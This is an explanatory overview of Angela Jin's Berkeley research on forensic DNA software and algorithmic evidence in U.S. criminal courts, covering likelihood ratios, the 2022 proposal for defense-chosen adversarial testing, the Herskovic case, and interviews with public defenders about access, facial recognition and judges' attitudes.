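# Angela Jin: research on forensic software and algorithmic evidence in U.S. criminal courts

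## Her education, her doctorate at Berkeley and the software she studies

Angela Jin is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies forensic software, the programs that American police, crime laboratories and prosecutors use to produce evidence against people accused of crimes. Some of these programs estimate blood alcohol from a breath sample, some classify a sound as a gunshot, and some match the marks on a bullet to a gun. Jin has worked mostly on probabilistic genotyping software (PGS), which compares a person's DNA with a crime-scene sample that often contains DNA from several people. She examines how outsiders, especially defense lawyers, can find out whether such software's results can be trusted.

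Most of this work is in three papers. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the defense should choose the tests a program has to pass. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024) reports on the difficulties of public defenders, the government-paid lawyers for people who can't afford one. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares a published standard for auditing DNA software with audits from laboratories. Jin is the third of six authors on the 2022 paper and the lead author of the other two.

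### Training, advisors and fellowships

Jin earned a B.S. in computer science at Cornell University. Her research there included *ReTail*, a paper on power management in cloud servers, written with Shuang Chen, Christina Delimitrou and José F. Martínez. It appeared in 2022 at HPCA, a computer architecture conference. A data center saves electricity by running its processors more slowly, but users still need their answers within a set time, so the operator has to estimate how far it can slow a machine down. *ReTail* proposes doing this with a deliberately simple learned model instead of an elaborate one.

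On her website, last updated on August 5, 2025, Jin (2025) calls herself a fifth-year Ph.D. student in computer science at Berkeley, advised by Niloufar Salehi. She doesn't give dates for her Cornell degree or her move to California, but a fifth-year student in the summer of 2025 would have started in 2020 or 2021. The latest evidence of her position is the April 2026 paper, which lists her at Berkeley in the byline and describes her as a researcher in algorithm auditing and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers). The paper doesn't give her job title or indicate whether she has finished her doctorate.

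Salehi is the only advisor Jin names on her site. On a 2022 conference poster about work by Rediet Abebe and colleagues, Jin thanks both Salehi and Ludwig Schmidt, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Washington, for advising her research at the time. The poster lists Abebe, a computer scientist then at Berkeley, and Rebecca Wexler, of Berkeley's law school, as collaborators, and Jin calls neither of them her advisor. Abebe is also the last author of the 2026 paper, by which time she had moved to research institutes in Tübingen, Germany.

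Two fellowships supported her research as of 2025: a Graduate Research Fellowship from the National Science Foundation and a fellowship in Computational Research for Equity in the Legal System (CRELS). Earlier, in 2022–23, she was in the first cohort of Berkeley's AI Policy Hub, which trained graduate students from different departments to turn technical research on AI into policy proposals. According to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort*, the Hub was launched in March 2022 by Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and a University of California technology research center called CITRIS and the Banatao Institute. Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke, who directed the CITRIS Policy Lab, ran the Hub.

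The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, provided at least part of the money. CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* credits the institute's support for the launch. The Hub took in 18 fellows over three cohorts. The other five in Jin's year were Alexander Asemota, Micah Carroll, Zoe Kahn, Zhouyan Liu and Cedric Whitney. All six presented their research at a symposium, which CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium* dates to April 20. Asemota, a statistician by training, was later the second author of the 2026 audit paper.

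Jin's own project at the Hub followed from the 2022 proposal. She planned to assess whether the proposed tests were technically feasible for DNA software, develop other ways of auditing these programs, and learn from defense lawyers what they needed when a case involved such software. The 2024 interview study addressed the lawyers' needs.

Jin's work at Berkeley also includes *"Code Your Own Experience!"*, a study of young people who conduct their own research on social media, written with Liza Gak, Andrea Gil and Salehi. Jin listed it as under submission in August 2025, and it does not appear to have come out since.

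### How a DNA sample becomes a number

A gun grip or a door handle can carry DNA from everyone who has touched it. A swab picks it all up together, and the resulting sample is called a DNA mixture.

A laboratory examines places in the genome, called loci, where a short stretch of DNA repeats and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Each person has two copies of every locus, one from each parent, and so normally shows one or two lengths there. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, a step called amplification. An instrument then sorts the fragments by length and draws a peak for each length it detects, with a taller peak where there is more DNA.

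A clean sample from one person is easy to read. Mixtures are harder. If two people contributed and a locus shows four peaks, for fragments of 12, 14, 15 and 17 repeats, there are three ways to split those lengths into two pairs. If two of the peaks are much taller than the others, they probably belong to the same person, but if all four are about equal, their heights don't show which belong together. Three people who share some lengths could also have produced the same peaks. Small quantities of DNA are harder still to interpret, because a real peak may fail to appear. The copying process also leaves small false peaks, known as stutter, beside the real ones. Norah Rudin, a forensic DNA consultant, said in the workshop proceedings *Probabilistic Genotyping* (National Academies, 2024) that a laboratory that amplifies the same sample five times may get five different results.

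To handle this ambiguity, PGS evaluates many possible combinations of contributors. It compares the peaks each combination would be likely to produce with the peaks the instrument recorded, and weights each combination by how well the two match. Specialists call this step deconvolution. The program then compares the weighted list with the DNA profile of the suspect, or "person of interest", and uses data on how common each length is in the population to calculate how strongly the sample points to that person.

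Much of the program's result depends on what people decide before and while they run it. The analyst supplies the evidence profile, a reference profile from the person of interest, and an estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture. Jin and colleagues call that estimate the most notable of the subjective inputs and say analysts often get it wrong. The laboratory chooses the two hypotheses for the program to compare, for instance that the mixture comes from the suspect and two unknown people, and that it comes from three unknown people. Someone also has to decide whether those unknown people might be relatives of the suspect, who would share more of his DNA than strangers do. Even earlier, the laboratory sets an analytical threshold, the height below which it ignores a peak as noise. A higher threshold can hide a faint contributor.

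None of this makes PGS worse than the manual methods that preceded it. Todd Bille, who works at the national laboratory of the U.S. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, told the same workshop that the software is less subjective than other techniques, uses more of the information in a profile, and can clear people whom older methods could not exclude. He also said that trained analysts should notice when an output does not fit the profile. Rudin's objection is harder to answer. A technician can check a breath tester against a solution of known alcohol content, but no one knows in advance what number a DNA program should give for a particular mixture. A laboratory can make up a mixture from known donors and see whether the program's results favor including them and excluding everyone else. That test is useful, but it is a much weaker check on whether an answer of ten million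 should have been ten thousand.

Laboratories have still adopted the software quickly. TrueAllele, one of the two leading programs, first appeared in an American courtroom in 2009, in the murder case *Commonwealth v. Foley*. According to Bille's figures, the number of laboratories using PGS rose from around 10 in 2016 to almost 90 in 2023. The makers of STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, announced in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories used their program and that it had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

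### The likelihood ratio

The number that comes out is a likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a competing hypothesis is true:

LR = P(evidence | H₁) ÷ P(evidence | H₂)

Here H₁ might be that the suspect contributed to the sample and H₂ that he did not. A ratio above 1 supports H₁, a ratio below 1 supports H₂, and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

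For example, suppose a stain from one person shows 12 and 14 repeats at one locus, and a suspect has the same pair. If 10% of the copies of that locus in the population have 12 repeats and 5% have 14, the probability that an unrelated person has the pair is 2 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 1 in 100. If the suspect left the stain, the probability that it shows this pair is 1, so the ratio is 1 / 0.01, or 100.

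The two-person mixture described above has four peaks of equal height. If the suspect is one contributor, the other must have the pair 15 and 17, which has probability 2 × p₁₅ × p₁₇, where each p is the share of copies in the population with that length. If two strangers left the mixture, there are six ways to divide the four lengths between them, each with probability 4 × p₁₂ × p₁₄ × p₁₅ × p₁₇. Dividing the first probability by the total for two strangers gives 1 ÷ (12 × 0.10 × 0.05), or about 17. The suspect's DNA is the same in both cases, but the evidence against him is six times weaker than with the earlier stain, because more combinations of other people could explain the mixture.

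American laboratories examine twenty or more loci and multiply the results, which is how ratios reach the millions and billions. PGS does a more elaborate version of the same sum:

LR = Σ wⱼ P(Sⱼ | H₁) ÷ Σ wⱼ P(Sⱼ | H₂)

Each Sⱼ is one possible assignment of DNA types to the contributors, and wⱼ is the weight the program gives it based on how well it fits the peaks under the software's model of how peaks behave. The analyst's estimate of the number of contributors determines which assignments the program considers, so a wrong estimate can change the answer even if the program has no bugs.

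The commonest mistake with a likelihood ratio is to read it as the probability that the suspect is the source, or worse, that he is guilty. To get from the ratio to a probability one also needs the prior odds, meaning the odds that he was a contributor on everything known before the DNA result. Bayes' rule then says:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose the laboratory reports a ratio of 1,000, and the rest of the case gives prior odds of 1 to 10,000, as it might if police picked the suspect out of a town of about 10,000 people with no other evidence against him. The posterior odds are 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10, which is a probability of 1 in 11, about 9%. A juror who hears that the evidence is "a thousand times more probable" if the suspect contributed may easily conclude that he did, though the odds are still ten to one that he did not. With a ratio of a million and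 the same prior odds, the probability would be about 99%. A ratio that is large enough for the case can therefore settle whose DNA is in the sample, provided that the model behind it is sound. But a person can leave DNA on an object without having committed a crime.

### What happens to the number in court

The prosecutor offers the ratio to the jury as part of the proof of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The defense lawyer can ask for the laboratory's records and validation studies (tests of the software on samples whose true answer is known), hire an expert, cross-examine the analyst, or try to keep the result out of the trial. The program itself is often hard to get. Wexler told the National Academies workshop that developers can withhold relevant information from the defense by claiming trade secrecy, and Rudin said that independent experts struggle to get access to the software, especially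 if its maker regards them as competitors.

The judge decides whether the jury sees the ratio and may hold an admissibility hearing before the trial. American courts mostly apply one of two tests. Under the older one, from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about an early lie detector, the relevant scientific community must generally accept the method. New York is among the states that still use this test. A program that dozens of laboratories run every day starts with an advantage under it, but the defense can argue that the relevant community includes statisticians and software engineers who could find fault with the program, as well as the forensic scientists who use it.

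All federal courts and some state courts instead follow the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Under *Daubert*, the judge looks at reliability more directly. The usual factors are whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. The factor about standards is important to Jin's later work. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court found that a PGS program complied with the relevant published standards and held that this weighed in favor of admitting its results.

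The outcome of a *Daubert* hearing can also depend on the particular sample. A laboratory's validation study is supposed to show which kinds of mixture the software has handled acceptably, for example by number of contributors or total amount of DNA. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, in which judges excluded PGS results because the samples fell outside the limits of the laboratory's own study. In a third, *U.S. v. Lewis*, the judge weighed similar considerations and admitted some of the DNA evidence but excluded the rest.

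## The 2022 proposal to let the defense choose the tests

The judges in *Ortiz* and *Johnston* asked whether the sample before them resembled the ones on which the laboratory had tested its software. In a paper presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Abebe and colleagues propose that the defense be able to ask this in every case and run the tests itself. They call the method robust adversarial testing. The word "adversarial" comes from both American criminal procedure, in which defense counsel has a duty to attack the prosecution's evidence, and machine learning, in which an adversarial tester looks for inputs that make a model fail.

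### What the existing checks miss

A defense lawyer who doubts a program can have an expert read its source code, look up the published validation studies, or try to run the program.

Reading the code can uncover serious mistakes. Wexler, one of the paper's authors, gave an example to the Senate in *Testimony of Rebecca Wexler* (2024). New York City's medical examiner had written its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and for years refused to show the code to defendants. After a court ordered disclosure, a defense expert found a function that discarded data from some calculations without alerting the user. The laboratory had added the function after the state's forensic science commission approved the program, and had not sought approval again. But an expert can confirm that a program carries out its statistical model correctly and still not know how often the model is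 wrong about a given kind of mixture.

Validation studies measure performance, but the people who conduct them often have a stake in the result. Abebe and colleagues looked at the eight TrueAllele studies in a 2021 draft review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Mark Perlin, the chief executive of Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, co-authored seven of them. The eighth was written by others, who thanked Perlin and two of his employees for guidance and comments. A court that relies on these studies is therefore relying largely on the company that sells the software, although a developer has to test its own product and its involvement doesn't make any of the findings wrong.

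Independent studies would fix that problem, but whoever designs a study still chooses the test samples, and those samples may be very different from the one in a particular case. NIST's draft listed more than 20 factors that affect how well DNA software performs, including the number of contributors, the amount of DNA, how much each person left, and whether the contributors are related.

Later evidence supports the proposal on this point. In the final version of NIST's review, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2024), Butler, Iyer and colleagues describe a comparison of STRmix and TrueAllele on 48 mixtures of two to four people. The two programs' likelihood ratios were within a factor of 100 in 79 of 152 comparisons, but differed by more than a factor of 10,000 in 40. Many of those ratios were in a range that analysts treat as inconclusive, so only 14 of the differences were informative. But for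 one mixture, STRmix gave a ratio of about ten million in favor of inclusion and TrueAllele gave a ratio of about one hundred million against it. Studies of other programs have also found that disagreement grows when a contributor left very little DNA.

The remaining option is for the defense to run the program. Several scholars and Upturn, a nonprofit that has argued in court for defense access, had already called for this. Abebe and colleagues agree but found no general method in these proposals for deciding which inputs matter to a client's case.

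### The definition

The 2022 proposal uses the hypothetical example of a DNA program that is right on 99% of mixtures and always wrong on the other 1%. If the defendant's sample belongs to the 1%, the program will be wrong about him despite its high overall accuracy. A validation study describes a population of samples and can't guarantee anything about a single new one. The proposal therefore recommends testing the program on narrower populations that resemble the defendant's sample.

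In their notation, a tool A takes inputs from a "data universe" Z and returns outputs, which for PGS are likelihood ratios. Q is a distribution over Z, which in practice means a set of test samples of one kind. The function check(A, Q) returns Pass if the tool performs acceptably on Q and Fail if it does not. F is a family of such distributions, and the defense chooses both F and the check. The definition is then:

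A passes (F, check)-robust adversarial testing if check(A, Q) = Pass for every distribution Q in F.

Suppose two people contributed to a sample containing 100 to 200 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram), and one of them left two to four times as much as the other. The defense could put three sets of two-person mixtures in F: one with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, one that laboratories analyzed on the same make of equipment as the sample, and one with the same range of contributor ratios. The tool has to pass on all three, so a good result on one set can't compensate for a bad result on another.

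Robust adversarial testing generalizes criteria from research on algorithmic fairness. A model can be accurate on average and still do badly for a particular group of people, so computer scientists developed criteria, such as multi-accuracy, that a model must satisfy within each of many groups. The authors considered reporting the tool's worst score, but chose pass or fail because judges and juries must eventually decide whether a tool is valid for the case. However, a juror who sees only "Fail" can't tell whether the tool missed the threshold by a little or a lot.

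### Data, matching samples and a threshold

The defense first assembles the data. Ideally it would have a database of every possible input with its true answer. Since no such database exists, the authors suggest pooling samples from existing validation studies. One public collection, PROVEDIt, has several hundred mixtures from two, three and four people.

Next the defense selects the test samples that share features with the case. If the crime-scene sample held 100 picograms of DNA, an expert might take every test sample with 95 to 105 picograms. The expert then repeats this for other features and for combinations, such as the same amount of DNA and the same number of contributors. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that a family with too many distributions, or with very specific ones, would rule out all statistical software.

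Finally, the defense chooses a metric and a passing score. One possible metric is the inclusion error rate, which the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended in 2016 for several forensic methods. For DNA software, this would be the share of tests in which the program implicates someone who did not contribute to the sample. The authors expect scientists to publish guidance on acceptable scores and to raise those scores as methods improve. They note that no one would now accept a program that reads handwritten digits with 80% accuracy, because others do far better.

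An inclusion error rate counts only results that support the wrong conclusion, so it does not resolve Rudin's objection about the size of the ratio. Calibration is a more demanding metric. If a program's ratios are sound, a ratio of about 1,000 should occur 1,000 times as often for true contributors as for other people. Checking this takes a great many comparisons when the ratios run into the millions. Butler and colleagues report that forensic DNA analysts use calibration checks less widely than simpler measures of how well a program separates contributors from non-contributors.

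An invented example shows how the choice of samples can change whether a tool passes. An expert collects 2,000 test samples and sets the maximum error rate at 10%. The tool errs on 40 of the 2,000, or 2%, which is well below the limit. But only 40 of the samples match the case in number of contributors and amount of DNA, and the tool errs on 6 of those, or 15%, so it fails on the samples that match the case.

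The prosecutor could reply that 40 samples aren't many. A tool with a true error rate of 10% on such samples would, by chance, make six or more errors in about one test out of five. Under the proposal, however, this uncertainty counts against the tool, because the check fails if a group is too small to estimate performance with high confidence.

That rule makes narrow matching expensive. Suppose the expert adds a third feature, only 20 samples still match, and the tool gets all 20 right. With no errors in n samples, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is

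1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20 this is about 14%, meaning that a tool that errs 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 20 samples in a row right. So a perfect score on 20 samples isn't enough to show that the error rate is below 10%. That takes 29 samples with no errors, or 46 with one. A defense lawyer who matches on enough features can therefore make almost any tool fail, because too few samples will match.

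### The Herskovic case

Jin's 2022 poster on the work of Abebe and colleagues explains the method using the real prosecution of Mayer Herskovic, a Hasidic man from Williamsburg, Brooklyn. The poster says he was convicted of a violent assault in 2013, but that was the year of the assault. Early on December 1, a group of men chased and beat Taj Patterson, who lost the sight in his right eye. Justice Danny Chun, who heard the case without a jury, found Herskovic guilty on September 23, 2016, according to the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office's *Williamsburg Man Convicted of Gang Assault* (2016). On March 16, 2017, Chun sentenced him to four years, but Herskovic won release pending appeal less than three hours later, as Gay City News reported in *Four-Year Sentence in Brutal Taj Patterson Assault Quickly Stayed*. New York's Appellate Division reversed the conviction and dismissed the indictment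 on October 10, 2018, in *People v Herskovic* (2018).

The physical evidence was DNA from Patterson's sneaker, which one of the attackers had pulled off and thrown onto a roof. Investigators recovered the shoe six days later. The sample held 97.9 picograms of DNA, just under the 100 that traditional testing required, so the medical examiner's laboratory used its own high-sensitivity method and then ran FST. According to the program, it was 695,000 times more probable that the DNA came from Herskovic and an unknown person than from two unknown people. When the laboratory assumed that Patterson, the shoe's owner, was one of the two contributors, the ratio for Herskovic being the other fell to 133.

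The appeal judges called 133 "a relatively insubstantial number". They also objected that the laboratory had used figures for a Caucasian population and had not accounted for Herskovic's Hasidic ancestry. In a community whose members share many ancestors, some DNA lengths are more common than elsewhere, so another member is more likely to match. If two lengths are each twice as common as the laboratory assumed, the ratio at that locus can fall from 100 to 25. This mattered because Patterson had described his attackers as Hasidic men, so the obvious alternative to Herskovic was another man from the same community.

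In the poster, F includes three sets of two-person mixtures: DNA as degraded as it would be after six days outdoors, samples of 95 to 105 picograms, and DNA from the Hasidic population of Williamsburg. The tool fails if its inclusion error rate exceeds 10%. According to the poster, no one had ever tested FST on such a genetically insulated population. The third set would therefore have been empty, and FST would have failed even without giving a wrong answer.

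The poster's statement that the defense could not scrutinize the software is harder to accept. Gay City News reported in *DNA Expert Challenges Mayer Herskovic’s Tie to Taj Patterson’s Assault* that Heather Coyle, a forensic scientist at the University of New Haven, testified for the defense that the DNA testing method was invalid and that a third person could have touched Herskovic and then the sneaker. But an expert can criticize a method without being able to measure how often it fails on samples like the one in the case, and the proposed tests would provide that measurement.

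The appeal court held that the evidence was legally sufficient to convict, then reweighed it and found it unconvincing. It did not find that FST was unreliable. Patterson could not identify any of his attackers, and he testified that the "ringleader" had pulled off his shoe and that Herskovic was not the ringleader. By then the medical examiner had retired FST after using it in about 1,350 cases over six years, according to the Brooklyn Eagle's *DNA lab techniques, 1 pioneered in New York, now under fire* (2017).

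### Relevance, known failures and missing data

The proposal gives the defense a great deal of power, and the authors rely mainly on the law of evidence to limit it. A judge can exclude irrelevant tests, so a lawyer whose case involves a two-person mixture should not be able to rely on a program's failures with five-person mixtures. But relevance is a weak limit, because evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Wexler called this "a pretty low bar" at the Senate hearing, in the transcript that Gilani (2024) published with *Senators Explore AI in Criminal Investigations and Prosecutions*.

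A lawyer could also choose samples on which the tool is already known to fail. Abebe and colleagues rule out the most extreme case, a test set made up of one known failure, and expect prosecutors to challenge other unreasonable choices. Their matching procedure also limits this kind of selection, because an expert who selects on a feature has to take all the samples that have it, including those the tool gets right. But the expert still chooses the features, and someone who tries all 1,140 sets of three will probably find one on which a sound program does badly by chance. Requiring the defense to name its features before running any tests would prevent most of this, but Abebe and colleagues do not propose it.

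When matching data do not exist, Jin and colleagues argue that the gap may itself show that no one has validated the tool well enough for the case. Butler and colleagues agree that assessing a DNA result requires validation data from samples of similar complexity, but they say good results on many harder samples can justify confidence in an easier one, even if few or no test samples match it closely. This seems right for some features. If a program makes no errors on hundreds of four-person mixtures with very little DNA, it would be odd to reject its result for a clean two-person mixture because only 20 samples match. The same reasoning would not have helped the prosecution with the Hasidic samples in Herskovic's case, because tests with more contributors or less DNA don't show how a program performs on a different population.

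Missing data will be a common problem. Butler (2024), in *Summarized Information from Publicly Accessible Validation Studies*, reviewed 72 published articles on PGS and 20 summaries of laboratories' own studies. Many lacked the details an outsider would need to sort samples by their resemblance to a case, such as how many DNA lengths the contributors had in common. Butler also found that the FBI's standards and the main professional guidelines specify what kinds of tests laboratories should perform but give little guidance on what level of performance is good enough. Neither a defense lawyer who wants a 10% limit nor a prosecutor who wants 20% would therefore have an accepted figure to cite.

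Abebe and colleagues concede that their framework "does not resolve what happens when the prosecution contests the choices". They argue that a failed attempt would still show exactly where the two sides disagree. That is useful, but a judge who may know little statistics would still have to make the hardest decisions.

### Access, experts and three remedies

The defense can't carry out its own tests unless it can run the program. Vendors have claimed trade secrecy and have also used contracts to bar independent audits. In one case, Cybergenetics at first told the defense team that it could view TrueAllele's source code only on a read-only iPad, taking notes with pen and paper. The team got better terms after a coalition of lawyers from around the country intervened, but most defendants can't expect that kind of help.

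Academic researchers have also had trouble getting access to the software. Wexler told the Senate in January 2024 that she and fellow researchers at Berkeley had tried to buy a research license for TrueAllele. Cybergenetics replied in a March 24, 2021 email to Abebe that it "does not provide research licenses". Wexler contrasted this with sworn testimony by company representatives that TrueAllele had been through peer review. She also cited a 2022 decision in which New York's highest court counted the company's free trial as a means of independent validation. A free trial would be enough for the tests in the 2022 paper only if it allowed dozens of runs for each kind of sample.

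Senator Tom Cotton asked Wexler why vendors would refuse. According to Gilani's transcript, she replied that she could not know their motives but believed they feared that close scrutiny would expose flaws. Armando Aguilar, an assistant police chief in Miami, said he could only imagine that they were worried about their intellectual property. Wexler said protective orders could address that worry, since courts in civil cases routinely use them to let one side examine the other's secrets without making them public. She also asked Congress to let police agencies spend federal grants on AI systems only if the vendors open them to independent researchers.

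A lawyer with access to a program still needs someone who can design the tests. The people who know the program best usually work for its maker, and some of them testify for the prosecution. Courts have not settled whether poor defendants have a right to a publicly funded software expert. Abebe and colleagues propose three remedies.

The first is a stock of ready-made affidavits in which scientists would explain a program's known weaknesses in terms a judge can follow. A lawyer could file one immediately and use it to justify the choice of test samples and passing score. The second is a shared testing tool for each program, with a database of samples. A lawyer could enter the features of a case and see how the program performs on similar samples. Scientists could write the affidavits from published research alone, but the testing tools require working copies of the software, or at least a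 large set of its results, so they depend on the access that Cybergenetics refused.

The third remedy is government money for public defenders to hire technical staff. The model is the Digital Forensics Unit at the Legal Aid Society in New York, where technologists and defense attorneys work together. The authors also want neutral bodies such as NIST to evaluate forensic software, but think a neutral evaluator is poorly placed to look for the inputs on which a program fails. Defenders already have a duty to look for weaknesses in the prosecution's case, and the authors hope that auditors who work with them will be harder for the industry to influence.

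## The interviews with public defenders, 2022 to 2024

Before defense lawyers can choose how to test a program, they have to know that the police or the laboratory used it, get access to it, and persuade a judge to listen. The 2022 proposal offered remedies for some of these problems but left open whether ordinary public defenders could use such tests. Jin and Salehi (2024) took up that question in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* by interviewing public defenders and people who help them with technology. They found that many of the obstacles arise before testing begins.

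The interviews were about computational forensic software (CFS), a term Jin and Salehi take from a bill in Congress. The term covers DNA programs as well as tools that police use mainly to find suspects, such as facial recognition and license plate readers.

Public defenders have little time to examine forensic software. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three-quarters of county-based defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 400 misdemeanors or 150 felonies per lawyer per year. In New Orleans, some defenders had to handle more than 19,000 misdemeanors a year, which left about seven minutes for each client.

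### How Jin and Salehi ran the interviews

The researchers recruited 17 people through a mailing list of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and their own contacts, then asked for introductions to people in other parts of the country. Thirteen were public defenders, whose experience ranged from one year to more than 20. The other four were two technologists, a scientist who helped lawyers with forensics, and an expert in technology law. Nine of the 17 had worked on cases in the Northeast, but only one had worked in the Midwest.

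The interviews ran from December 2022 to August 2023. They were mostly held by video, lasted about an hour each, and produced 15.3 hours of recordings. Jin and Salehi asked participants about their work, then about their experience with one to three particular tools. In some interviews they also showed storyboards, short illustrated stories about an imaginary prosecution that relied on PGS. One showed a lawyer choosing test samples, as in the 2022 proposal. Another showed government testing under the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, the bill from which the term CFS comes. A third showed a "model card", a short standard document about how a model performs. Participants discussed how they would present such results to a judge or jury, but nobody ran a test, so the study shows only how defenders expected the proposal to work.

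Jin and Salehi labeled the interview transcripts line by line and grouped the labels into 20 narrow themes, such as "judge siding with prosecution" and "lab communicating with prosecution". They combined these into 11 broader themes and then into three: the practices of software makers and users, the attitudes of judges and jurors, and the shortage of experts.

A study like this can show what kinds of problems occur, but not how often. The sample was small and not random, and it included no judges, jurors, prosecutors, police officers, laboratory analysts or developers. When a defender said that a prosecutor had dropped evidence to avoid scrutiny, Jin and Salehi had no prosecutor's account to compare with it. The participants also probably knew more about software than most of their colleagues, since six of the 13 lawyers already acted as go-betweens for other lawyers and technical experts.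 A typical defender may therefore find these cases even harder, although people with bad experiences of the software may also have been more willing to talk about it.

### What defenders can't find out

One public defender with more than 20 years of experience heard from a DNA expert that the local laboratory was validating a PGS program. The lawyer asked the laboratory and learned that it was already using the program, though its reports didn't seem to mention it.

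A lawyer can miss the change because the numbers look similar. A traditional DNA report might put the probability that a random person has the defendant's profile at 1 in 5 billion. A PGS report might describe the evidence as 5 billion times more probable if the defendant and two unknown people contributed than if three unknown people did. A lawyer who doesn't recognize the second figure as a likelihood ratio wouldn't know to ask about the model and the analyst's choices that produced it.

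Sometimes the lawyers knew about the software but found that the records they wanted didn't exist. The technology law expert once asked a company for its bug reports and learned that it had none. Another participant said that local police only had to keep a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 results from a facial recognition search. A third had found no study of a widely used gunshot detector in big cities, where tall buildings and traffic might affect how well it locates a sound.

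When the information existed, companies and agencies often withheld it as a trade secret. Some companies offered access under nondisclosure agreements, but the technology law expert described agreements that, read strictly, would have prevented an expert who found a fault from telling the court without the company's consent. Other lawyers waited for records while their clients sat in jail, or received the records just before trial.

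Defenders also complained that laboratories ran PGS only on the prosecution's hypotheses. The earlier example of a one-person stain shows how much this can matter. The two DNA lengths at the locus had frequencies p = 0.10 and q = 0.05, and the ratio was 100 against an unrelated stranger. If the defense thinks that the defendant's brother left the stain, the relevant probability is that a full brother has the same pair:

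(1 + p + q + 2pq) ÷ 4 = 0.29

The ratio falls from 100 to about 3.4. A report that compares the defendant only with unrelated people gives no hint of this.

A defense lawyer can ask the laboratory to rerun the program with different hypotheses. But one defender said that laboratories often told the prosecutor about such requests and sought permission first, which could reveal the defense's strategy. Another said that if the defense reveals a problem with the DNA early on, "the prosecutor is going to try to fix" it. Two participants, however, had no trouble consulting their local laboratory. Where laboratories do tell prosecutors, the defense would need a way to run its tests in confidence.

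### From a facial recognition search to an eyewitness

Facial recognition can lead to an arrest without becoming evidence that the defense can challenge. An officer starts with an image of an unknown person, such as a security camera still, and sometimes edits it before searching a database of known faces. The program returns a ranked list of candidates. The officer picks the one who seems most likely and gives the name to the detective as a lead. Under many departments' rules, that lead is not enough for an arrest.

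The detective then shows a witness six photographs, including one of the person from the search. If the witness picks that person, the police arrest them. At trial, the prosecutor presents the witness's identification and leaves out the search.

An admissibility hearing covers only evidence that one side wants the jury to see, so the defense can't use one to challenge the facial recognition search. The defense can object to the photo lineup, but according to the public defender who described this sequence, courts consider whether the lineup itself was unduly prejudicial and don't much care how the suspect's photograph got into it. This lawyer had asked judges to extend admissibility hearings to investigative uses of facial recognition, and most had refused.

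Police generally defend facial recognition by saying it only generates leads. That is a good argument if officers then find independent evidence, such as stolen goods in the suspect's home. A photo lineup is much weaker support. The program searches for faces that resemble the one in the image, so an innocent person near the top of its list will probably look like the culprit, and a witness may choose that person because of the resemblance. Identification experts raised the same concern in a Washington Post investigation, according to the summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*.

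For *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), the Post also obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations from departments in 15 states and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. The awards summary adds that at least 15 departments, in 12 states, arrested people after a match without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. These departments are not a random sample either, but the records make it hard to dismiss the defenders' complaints as a few lawyers' suspicions.

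In Florence, Kentucky, police made four such arrests, according to a January 2025 Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were then pending. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the officers and said they should be free to use common sense and the methods available to them. The guilty plea suggests that a search can find the right person, but it doesn't show how often searches are wrong. The Marshall Project (2023) quotes a Georgetown Law report that found that in some cases facial recognition had been "the primary, if not the only, piece of evidence" linking someone to a crime.

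Several participants thought that police deliberately concealed their use of the technology. One described "parallel constructions", in which officers describe the investigation without saying how they first identified the suspect. A defense lawyer who is given such an account doesn't know there is any technology to test.

### Judges and jurors

When a software result reaches the courtroom, the defense has to convince judges and jurors who may already trust it. One defender said they think a machine must be reliable because it has no feelings. Several mentioned a "CSI effect", named after the television series, in which jurors treat DNA as the answer to every question. Participants also described judges who admitted PGS results because they considered them ordinary DNA evidence. Traditional methods are widely accepted for a large, clean sample from one person, but that doesn't show how well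 a program interprets a small mixture from four people.

The technology law expert gave the example of a likelihood ratio of 800 octillion, or 8 followed by 29 zeros. The expert said jurors have no idea what such a number means, so they hear it as certainty. The ratio usually doesn't account for ordinary laboratory mistakes. If a laboratory mixed up two samples at a hypothetical rate of once in every 10,000 cases, that risk would matter far more than whether the ratio was a billion or an octillion.

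Error rates might help, but the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as an error. For example, a facial recognition program might run 100 searches for people who are all in its database, and put the right person first in 60 searches and somewhere in the top ten in 90. A prosecutor could correctly describe this as 90% success, and the defense could correctly say that the top result was wrong 40% of the time. The 2022 proposal lets the defense choose the metric, but the prosecutor can still offer the jury a different one, and several participants doubted that jurors or judges would follow the argument.

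Defenders also thought that many judges deferred to police and prosecutors. One said that judges in their jurisdiction had to be reappointed and might not be if they ruled against a tool that the police department considered necessary. Without interviews with judges, this is only a defender's explanation, and a judge might simply have found the evidence reliable.

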